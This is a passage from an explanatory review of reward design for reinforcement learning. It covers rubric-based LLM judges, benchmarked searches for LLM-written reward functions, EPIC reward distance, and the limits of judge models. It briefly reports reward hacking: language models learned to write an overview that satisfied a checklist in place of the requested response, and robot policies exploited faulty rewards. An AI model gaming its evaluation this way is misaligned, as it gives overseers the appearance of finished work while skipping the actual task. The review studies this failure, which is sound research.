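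The judge's accuracy still matters. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared an 8-billion-parameter model that wrote its verdicts with a simple classifier trained on the internal activations of a 1.7-billion-parameter model. On science questions, the smaller judge agreed much better with GPT-4o's verdicts, scoring 0.84 out of 1 against 0.61. Training with the smaller judge raised the policy's rubric score from 0.23 to 0.64, compared with 0.59 for the larger judge, which took 10.7 times as long to compute the rewards. Agreement with GPT-4o, which can be measured before training a policy, predicted the better judge for training in this case, but the two judges' agreement scores differed widely.

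Splitting a judgement into parts can also make it more reliable. *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026) describes training an agent to operate a phone. Its developers first used a single verdict on whether the agent had finished the task, then replaced it with a list of specific conditions that all had to hold and had the judge assess each attempt five times. The agent's success rate rose from 72.5 to 77.4 per cent, though the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the list from that of repeated judging.

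Few studies directly compare rewards from checkers with learned rewards, and checkers don't always give better results. *SeekJudge* (2026) reports that an agent working in the presentation program Impress succeeded on 36.5 per cent of test tasks after training with a learned judge, 6.1 percentage points more than after training with a rule-based checker.

#### Ties and partial credit

Rubrics can also give responses scores that barely differ. If three criteria have weights of 5, 3 and 2, a response that meets only the first earns 5 points, and so does one that meets only the other two. The policy then gets no signal about which is better. *LexReward* (2026), on legal writing, combines rubric and preference feedback to address such ties. It turns clear differences in rubric scores into preference pairs and fits an ordinary reward model to them.

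Adding more criteria tends to reduce the variance of the combined score. If a response has an independent 50 per cent chance of meeting each of four equally weighted criteria, each verdict has a variance of 0.25, but their average has a variance of 0.0625. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) proves a more general version of this result and proposes not combining the criteria into a single reward. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, keep a single reward but give more weight to criteria that distinguish between the current responses. Their method averaged 1.7 points more than a standard one across four sets of tasks.

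Partial credit can also teach a model only the easier part of a task. Shang and colleagues trained a language model to follow two instructions at once, such as starting with a verb and meeting some other constraint. One reward gave half a point for each instruction followed, and the other gave one point only if the response followed both. When one instruction was much easier at the start, partial credit sometimes led the model to learn only that one, while the all-or-nothing reward taught both. Responses that followed the easy instruction were common and scored above average under partial credit, so training concentrated on them.

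The language model could learn from an all-or-nothing reward because it occasionally followed both instructions before training began. In the drawer task, a reward given only for success teaches an untrained arm nothing. Even when a model sometimes succeeds before training, all-or-nothing rewards aren't always better. In some of the experiments, partial credit worked and the all-or-nothing reward failed.

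Policies can also exploit rubrics. In early experiments for *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025), some models learned to write an overview of the requested response instead of the response itself, apparently because the overview satisfied the checklist. A developer who notices this can add a criterion against it, which is easier than finding the cause of a similar fault in a neural network.

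### Deciding before the full run

A team can safely use a benchmark to discard a reward model that ranks responses very badly. It can also use the benchmark to choose a reward model for best-of-N sampling, because only the order of the scores affects which response is selected. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N sampling.

A high benchmark score is a poor reason to download a particular reward model for reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues recommend copying the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model and applying it to the team's own starting model and prompts. The team can then generate several responses to each of a few hundred prompts with its policy, label some pairs, and measure the reward model's accuracy on those pairs and the spread of its scores. This takes few resources compared with a full run, and it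 tests the reward model on the kind of responses it will score at the start of training.

The team can't rely on any of these tests to choose between two reasonably good reward models, so it has to train policies with both if the choice matters. The tests also can't show how long to train. With the reasoning judges of Raychev and colleagues, the largest policy peaked at around step 130 and then got worse, while the two smallest were still near their best at the end, around step 460.

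The reward alone won't show where that peak is, as the collapse under RRM-32B showed, so someone has to evaluate the policy independently during the run. This is easy when the questions have known answers. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) compared the reward with an answer key on all 25,600 responses in each run and confirmed that the average reward never exceeded the policy's true accuracy. For stories or advice, people or a second judge must rate samples from several points in the run, and a second judge from the same model family as the first may share its mistakes.

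## What do the savings cost when methods are compared on equal terms?

Most of the savings described so far were reported by teams testing their own methods. Each team chose its own tasks, language model, learning algorithm and number of training runs, so a designer can't tell from the published figures which method would do best with, say, 40 runs. In *RF-Agent*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) organised the reward search as a tree and reported better results than earlier methods on 17 control tasks. Liu and colleagues also tested MLREF on 17 tasks, but they ran each search three times and kept the best of the three rewards. Someone who runs the search once should expect a worse result, and running it three times triples the training.

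Luck strongly affects any single search. In *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, Cardenoso and Caarls (2025) found that the average reward function written by a language model fails, so a designer needs several runs to find a good one.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* removes many of these differences. Its software, BIRD (Benchmark for Iterative Reward Design), splits a search into steps such as writing rewards, training policies and choosing a winner. Methods that share a step run the same code for it.

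### Six methods on 21 tasks

The researchers compared six published methods on 21 simulated control tasks. Ten tasks come from Meta-World, and five come from the physics simulator MuJoCo and include running, hopping and reaching. Four come from Assistax, where a robot arm helps a patient, for example by feeding them or scratching an itch. The other two come from HumanoidBench, where a humanoid walks or crawls.

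Claude Opus 5 wrote every reward, and within each benchmark every method trained its policies with the same algorithm and settings. Five of the methods wrote eight rewards in each of five rounds and trained a policy on each reward, so each search took 40 training runs, while CARD's took only four. The researchers repeated each search ten times on Meta-World and MuJoCo and five times on the other tasks.

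REvolve, which keeps several separate groups of reward functions and combines them within each group, did best overall. It fell behind only on the humanoid tasks, where RDA did better. None of the other methods consistently beat another by more than the uncertainty in the results. RF-Agent's tree search and R*'s refitted weights therefore did not reliably beat Eureka, although each method had beaten it in its own paper.

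Equal budgets may have put some methods at a disadvantage. RF-Agent had five rounds instead of its published 11, so its tree had less time to grow. REvolve had five rounds instead of seven and three groups instead of 13, yet it still performed best.

The comparison also left out most of the methods that aim to save training. BIRD can run 14 methods, including ROSKA, LaRes and the Gran Turismo system, but those three weren't among the six it compared. ORSO and URDP aren't among the 14. BIRD lists as a limitation that it did not study computational efficiency or ways to cut costs. CARD's results are therefore its main evidence on what is lost when a method saves a lot of training.

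### Four runs instead of 40

CARD used about a tenth as many simulator steps as the other methods. It did worse on the 15 Meta-World and MuJoCo tasks where the researchers ran it, but by less than they expected given the difference in training. They suggest that training on more rewards in each round brings diminishing returns.

The tenfold saving comes entirely from CARD training on one reward per round instead of eight, over four rounds instead of five, and not from the order check. In BIRD, the check sorts stored episodes into successes and failures using a success flag that Meta-World provides. The MuJoCo tasks have no such flag, so the check passes every reward. A person or a judge model could label the episodes instead, but CARD would then depend on the accuracy of those labels.

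The results also don't show whether CARD's feedback is better than Eureka's with the same number of training runs. Testing that would require stopping Eureka after four runs, as CARD does, but a single round of Eureka in BIRD takes eight.

How much a designer loses by cutting runs probably depends on how rare good rewards are. If half of the rewards a model writes would train a successful policy, a search with four runs would find at least one of them 94 per cent of the time, even without learning from feedback. If only one reward in ten would work, four runs would find one 34 per cent of the time, and 40 runs more than 98 per cent. The published methods had already reached roughly their best possible scores on six of the ten Meta-World tasks, so the extra 36 runs could improve little.

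On harder tasks, the loss can be much larger. When Lee and colleagues varied the number of rewards per round in RDA on two difficult tasks, they got these results:

| Training runs per search | Success | Match with the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| 20 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.46 |

Halving the number of runs made the results only slightly worse, but halving it again made them much worse. Given this pattern, a designer could budget for a few runs at first and add more only if none of the policies succeeds.

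Runs also take much longer on some tasks. A HumanoidBench search took about 24 hours on an H200, a data-centre graphics card, so a tenfold reduction would save more than 21 hours per search.

#### Stopping runs early

The researchers also looked for a better method by changing RDA one step at a time. They tried 24 versions on four hard Meta-World tasks. Most versions used fewer or shorter runs to save compute, so they also served as an unintended test of early stopping.

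One version trained 24 policies per search and stopped each run early based on the candidate's own reward. It used 10.7 million steps per search, and its average success rate was 0.13 higher than RDA's. The same version without early stopping used 24.8 million steps and did no better than RDA. Early stopping therefore saved 57 per cent of the steps with no visible loss in success rate, and both versions used fewer steps than RDA's 40 million. However, each was tested with only three searches per task, and both used expert recordings that RDA didn't have. A gentler stopping rule used 19.4 million steps and also did no better than RDA, so the gain of 0.13 may be luck.

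#### Getting more from 40 runs

The last version, ERA-U, went back to 40 full runs and beat RDA by 0.21. It adds five fairly simple changes:

- The language model describes its design before writing the code.
- The system keeps each policy from the point in training where it earned the most reward.
- The judge model gives a continuous score, and gives it twice.
- The judge sees the simulator's state as well as the video.
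- The current reward stays in place until another one beats it.

ERA-S differs only in ranking policies by the benchmark's own measure instead of a judge's rating. The researchers ranked all the methods with a Bradley–Terry model, in which each search by one method was compared with each search by another on the same task. ERA-S came first and ERA-U second, and both kept their places when the researchers excluded every task used during development.

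ERA-U is never given the benchmark score, but it clearly outranked every published method that is, except REvolve. A designer with a fixed budget may gain more from a few small changes to an ordinary search than from a complicated new one.

### Thirty changes and four clear gains

To find out which parts of these systems matter, the researchers tested 30 design choices separately. They switched each one on in Eureka, RDA and CARD wherever it applied, on six Meta-World tasks and three MuJoCo tasks, with five searches for each combination. They measured the effect as

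Δ = (score with the choice − score without it) / standard deviation of the baseline scores

which puts different tasks on a common scale. If the baseline methods' scores on a task have a standard deviation of 0.2, a choice that raises success from 0.5 to 0.6 has an effect of 0.5. The researchers then averaged the effects over methods and tasks.

Only four choices clearly helped:

| Choice | What changes |
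|---|---|
| Best checkpoint | The system evaluates the version of the policy that earned the most under its own reward, instead of the last version |
| Summarised feedback | The language model gets a summary of the evaluation |
| Task success as the score | The system ranks rewards by whether their policies complete the task |
| Four-turn history | The language model sees the last four turns of the search |

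With 30 choices and 95 per cent intervals, chance alone would make about one useless choice look helpful, so one of the four that looked helpful may not help.

Keeping the best checkpoint is the most attractive of them, because it needs no extra training and no benchmark score. If a policy's return reaches 300 after 600,000 steps and falls to 200 by the end of the run, the final policy would make the reward look worse than it is. But if the reward is faulty, the checkpoint with the highest return may be the one that exploits the fault most.

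#### Why per-term feedback didn't stand out

Two of the 30 choices gave the language model information about individual reward terms, and neither was among the four that clearly helped. This seems to contradict earlier results, since Eureka did much worse without its log of reward terms, and CARD could do much worse when it lost any one of its three kinds of feedback.

Both findings can be true, partly because the experiments tested different things. Sun and colleagues removed feedback from a system they had built around all three kinds, and tested it on three Meta-World tasks. The BIRD experiments added feedback to existing systems and averaged the results over nine tasks. If a log of reward terms helps a lot on two tasks and does nothing on the other seven, the average effect will be small and uncertain. The lack of a clear average benefit therefore doesn't show that the log is useless.

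The tasks also differ. In Eureka, the log mattered much more on high-dimensional tasks, such as controlling a robot hand with many joints. None of the nine tasks in BIRD's test is high-dimensional. Each action consists of four numbers for the Meta-World arm and two or three for the three MuJoCo robots.

Stronger language models may also need the log less. Eureka's test used GPT-4 and CARD's test dates from 2024, whereas Claude Opus 5 may be able to work out from the code that one term will dominate the others. BIRD didn't vary the model, so its results don't show how much this matters.

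A designer probably loses little by keeping the log, since it comes from runs that have to happen anyway, but an extra training run just to collect it is hard to justify.

Several forms of trajectory-level feedback also failed to stand out, including an analysis of the policy's behavior in the prompt and repeated ratings by a judge model. This is surprising because video analysis helped a great deal on two tasks in Lee and colleagues' experiments. Those tasks were harder, and one included an instruction about how to push a package. A success rate can't measure whether the policy followed that instruction.

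### More rewards per round or more rounds?

A designer with a fixed number of runs still has to decide how to divide them. With 16 runs, they could train on 16 rewards at once, with no feedback between them, or revise a single reward 15 times.

The BIRD paper tests how much the split of rewards into rounds matters by running Eureka on the ten Meta-World tasks with a total of 80 rewards, using 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 80 per round. It also looks at the first 16 rewards from each search. With 16 rewards, the split rarely mattered, but a single round did worst on peg insertion, pick-and-place and drawer opening. A pushing task showed the opposite pattern, though the difference was within the normal variation between searches.

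Ma and colleagues found something similar in the original Eureka experiments. Writing 32 rewards in one round gave lower scores than writing 16, training on them and using the results to write 16 more.

With 80 rewards, even the single round came within about 0.01 of the average success from ten rounds of eight, and the two were also about equal on the three hardest tasks. A designer who can do 80 training runs on tasks like these may therefore gain little from feedback of any kind, because one of the 80 rewards is likely to work anyway. Feedback seems to be most valuable when runs are scarce and the task is hard.

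Changing the number of rewards from round to round didn't help either. The researchers tried one schedule that started with 40 rewards and ended with five, and another that did the reverse. The two schedules' results differed by only 0.01, and neither differed by more than 0.02 on average from using eight rewards in every round or all 80 at once.

On many tasks, the way 16 runs are divided into rounds has so little effect that researchers can choose the split to suit their hardware. If a run takes half an hour, 16 rounds of one reward take eight hours, however many machines are available. Four rounds of four take two hours on four machines, and one round of 16 takes half an hour on 16 machines. Four rounds of four is a sensible default when the difficulty of the task is unknown, because it still leaves three chances to use feedback.

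### Do better policies come from better rewards?

Later rounds often produce better policies. Whether they also bring the reward closer to what the designer wants is a separate question, and BIRD tested one version of it by measuring how far each reward was from the benchmark's reference reward.

They used EPIC distance. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) introduced it to compare two rewards without training a policy on either. It removes the effects of potential shaping and rescaling, which don't change the best policy.

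To remove shaping, it replaces each reward R with

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[ γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′) ]

S, A and S′ are randomly drawn states and actions, and E averages over them. Suppose a shaping function Φ adds 1 to the value of the current state s. Shaping subtracts Φ(s) from the reward for leaving s, so the first term falls by 1. The average reward for leaving s also falls by 1, and because the formula subtracts that average, the two changes cancel. The other terms cancel the effect of the next state and any constant in the same way.

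EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a sample of steps and converts it into a distance:

D = √( (1 − ρ) / 2 )

The distance is calculated from correlation, which doesn't depend on scale, so multiplying a reward by ten doesn't change the distance. It is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for unrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones. A correlation of 0.92 gives a distance of 0.2.

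On Meta-World, the rewards from Eureka, RDA and CARD were about 0.2 from the reference, compared with 0.65 for random rewards, so the language model produced a reward quite similar to the benchmark's from the start. Over five rounds, the distance fell significantly in only one of 40 method-task combinations and rose significantly in ten. On four MuJoCo tasks, only CARD's rewards moved closer on average, mainly because its first attempts on two of the tasks were almost as far from the reference as random rewards.

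Closeness also didn't predict the benchmark score, since the correlations in the first section were near zero. Ma and colleagues saw a related pattern in Eureka, where rewards that correlated only weakly with the human-written ones often trained better policies, especially on hard tasks.

#### When the distance is informative

Gleave and colleagues reached a more encouraging conclusion in a maze where an agent has to go around a wall to reach a goal. They compared several rewards with the true one, using steps from a random policy, an expert and a mixture of the two:

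| Reward | Distance, random policy | Distance, expert | Distance, mixture | True return after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from reward values | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| Learned from demonstrations | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 |
| Deliberate trap | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

A policy trained on the true reward earned −5.2. The distance clearly separates the two good learned rewards from the bad one, but that gap is very large. BIRD's rewards were much closer together, mostly between 0.2 and 0.45 from the reference, so differences in how easy they were to learn from could well have outweighed differences in distance.

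The theory leaves room for this too. Gleave and colleagues prove that the loss from training on the wrong reward is at most

16 × K × ‖R‖ × D / (1 − γ)

where ‖R‖ is the typical size of the true reward and K is at least 1, and larger if the sample of steps misses places that the best policies visit. With a discount of 0.99, a reward of size 1 at every step and a distance of 0.2, the limit is at least 320. But the worst possible loss with such a reward is only 200, so the guarantee says nothing at that distance.

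The trap in the last row of the table matches the true reward everywhere except near one remote spot, where it gives more reward than the goal does. The expert almost never goes there, so the distance over the expert's steps is nearly zero, yet a policy trained on the trap does worse than any other in the table. Gleave and colleagues recommend a broad sample for this reason.

The BIRD researchers took their steps from competent policies, the kind of narrow sample Gleave and colleagues warn about. An expert that opens the drawer doesn't linger on the handle, so its steps would barely test a reward that overvalues holding on. The BIRD result is therefore good evidence that this particular distance doesn't predict training success, but weaker evidence about how well the rewards match the reference overall.

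### High scores and strange behavior

The reference reward is only an attempt to express what its designer wanted, so two BIRD researchers watched 257 clips of trained policies without knowing which method produced each. They rated how fully the policy completed the task and, except on MuJoCo, how natural the behavior looked.

| Benchmark | Clips | Correlation between completion ratings and scores | Average score | Average completion rating |
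|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | 79 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| MuJoCo | 41 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Assistax | 70 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| HumanoidBench | 67 | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.10 |

The ratings and scores agree well on Meta-World because anyone can see whether a drawer is open. On Assistax, the raters were too generous. The arm often reached the patient and held a plausible pose, but the raters couldn't see whether the tool was touching its target.

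On HumanoidBench, the raters had good reason to score policies lower than the benchmark's reward did. Nine of the 67 learned policies earned more than 75 per cent of the reward that counts as success, but the raters judged all nine unnatural, with the humanoids flailing their limbs as they moved. To check whether the learning algorithm was to blame, the researchers wrote two simple policies by hand, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place. Both earned a comparable reward, so the fault lies in the benchmark's reward.

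A policy can also score well and still cause harm. One policy for scratching an itch scored well on the reference reward but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain. It scored well even though the reference reward includes terms for contact force. A log of forces would have shown the problem immediately, whereas a video might not have.

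Across all the benchmarks, 75 clips had high completion ratings, and 11 of these looked very unnatural. Using fewer training runs doesn't make such failures less likely, and a more efficient search could reach them sooner if it ranks rewards only by score.

Preferences could in principle guide a search toward the way of walking people want, but people may not agree on what that is. On the few clips that both raters saw, their ratings correlated at 0.83 for completion but only 0.54 for naturalness. A designer who collects preferences about style should therefore ask several people or state in advance what counts as natural. The correlations are rough because they come from only two raters, who were also the study's authors, but people are unlikely to disagree about the flailing humanoids.

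### Judge models and good policies

Using a judge model instead of a person saves hours of watching videos and lets a search run on tasks that have no success test. BIRD used Claude Opus 5 as the judge and compared its ratings with the benchmark scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

People's ratings differed from the benchmark scores by about 0.23 on average, whether the policy was poor or good. The judge did about as well as people on low-scoring policies and slightly better on intermediate ones. On high-scoring policies, its average error was about 0.42. Ratings can't go above 1, so an error that large means the judge often rated good policies far too low. People made much smaller errors on these policies, so flaws in the benchmark scores probably don't explain the judge's larger error.

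A judge like this can help a search in its early rounds, when most policies fail, but become less useful as the policies improve. It might rate a policy that succeeds 90 per cent of the time below one that succeeds 60 per cent of the time, and the search would then discard the better reward. ERA-U still ranked high, so the signal is useful overall, but the researchers suggest that it could limit how good the final policy gets. The same weakness is a reason for caution about Lee and colleagues' alignment scores, which also came from a judge model.

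Other experiments have found similar limits. In *OSCAR* (2026), GPT-5 classified 100 real robot clips, half of them successes, using 32 frames from each, and matched the human label on 78. Random guessing would have matched about 50.

Errors at that rate increase the number of episodes needed to compare policies. Suppose one policy succeeds 60 per cent of the time and another 70 per cent, and the judge misclassifies 22 per cent of successes and 22 per cent of failures. The measured success rates would be about 56 and 61 per cent. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 5.6, so it takes about three times as many episodes to detect.

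*Keep or Roll Back?* (2026) measured this downside in a system that had to decide whether to keep each update to a robot's policy. A small vision-language model judged pairs of episodes from the old and new policies until a statistical test reached a decision or the budget ran out. The test reached a decision on 6 of 15 updates, typically after 300 pairs. When the simulator's success check replaced the model, the test reached a decision on 8, typically after 210 pairs. With the model as judge, the system never kept an update that an independent judge rejected, but it discarded two real improvements, mostly because the test ran out of budget. Running episodes takes far less computing than training, but discarding a good policy wastes the training run that produced it.

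Judges also disagree more about things that are hard to see. *Reconstruction or Semantics?* (2026) found that judge models agreed closely on simple robot tasks but varied more when the outcome depended on contact, stacking or precise positions. It chose the two judges that agreed most closely. Using two judges reduces dependence on any one model, but they can agree because both missed the same detail.

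BIRD recommends giving a judge the measurements that the task depends on, such as speed for a running task. For the itch-scratching arm, that would be contact force. ERA-U already shows its judge the simulator's states, though no experiment isolates how much this helps. More measurements won't help if the video or the instructions are wrong, and BIRD reports both problems. Some of its task descriptions were inaccurate, and some camera angles hid the part of the scene that mattered. The judge scored those clips anyway, and the researchers discovered the problem only when people watched them.
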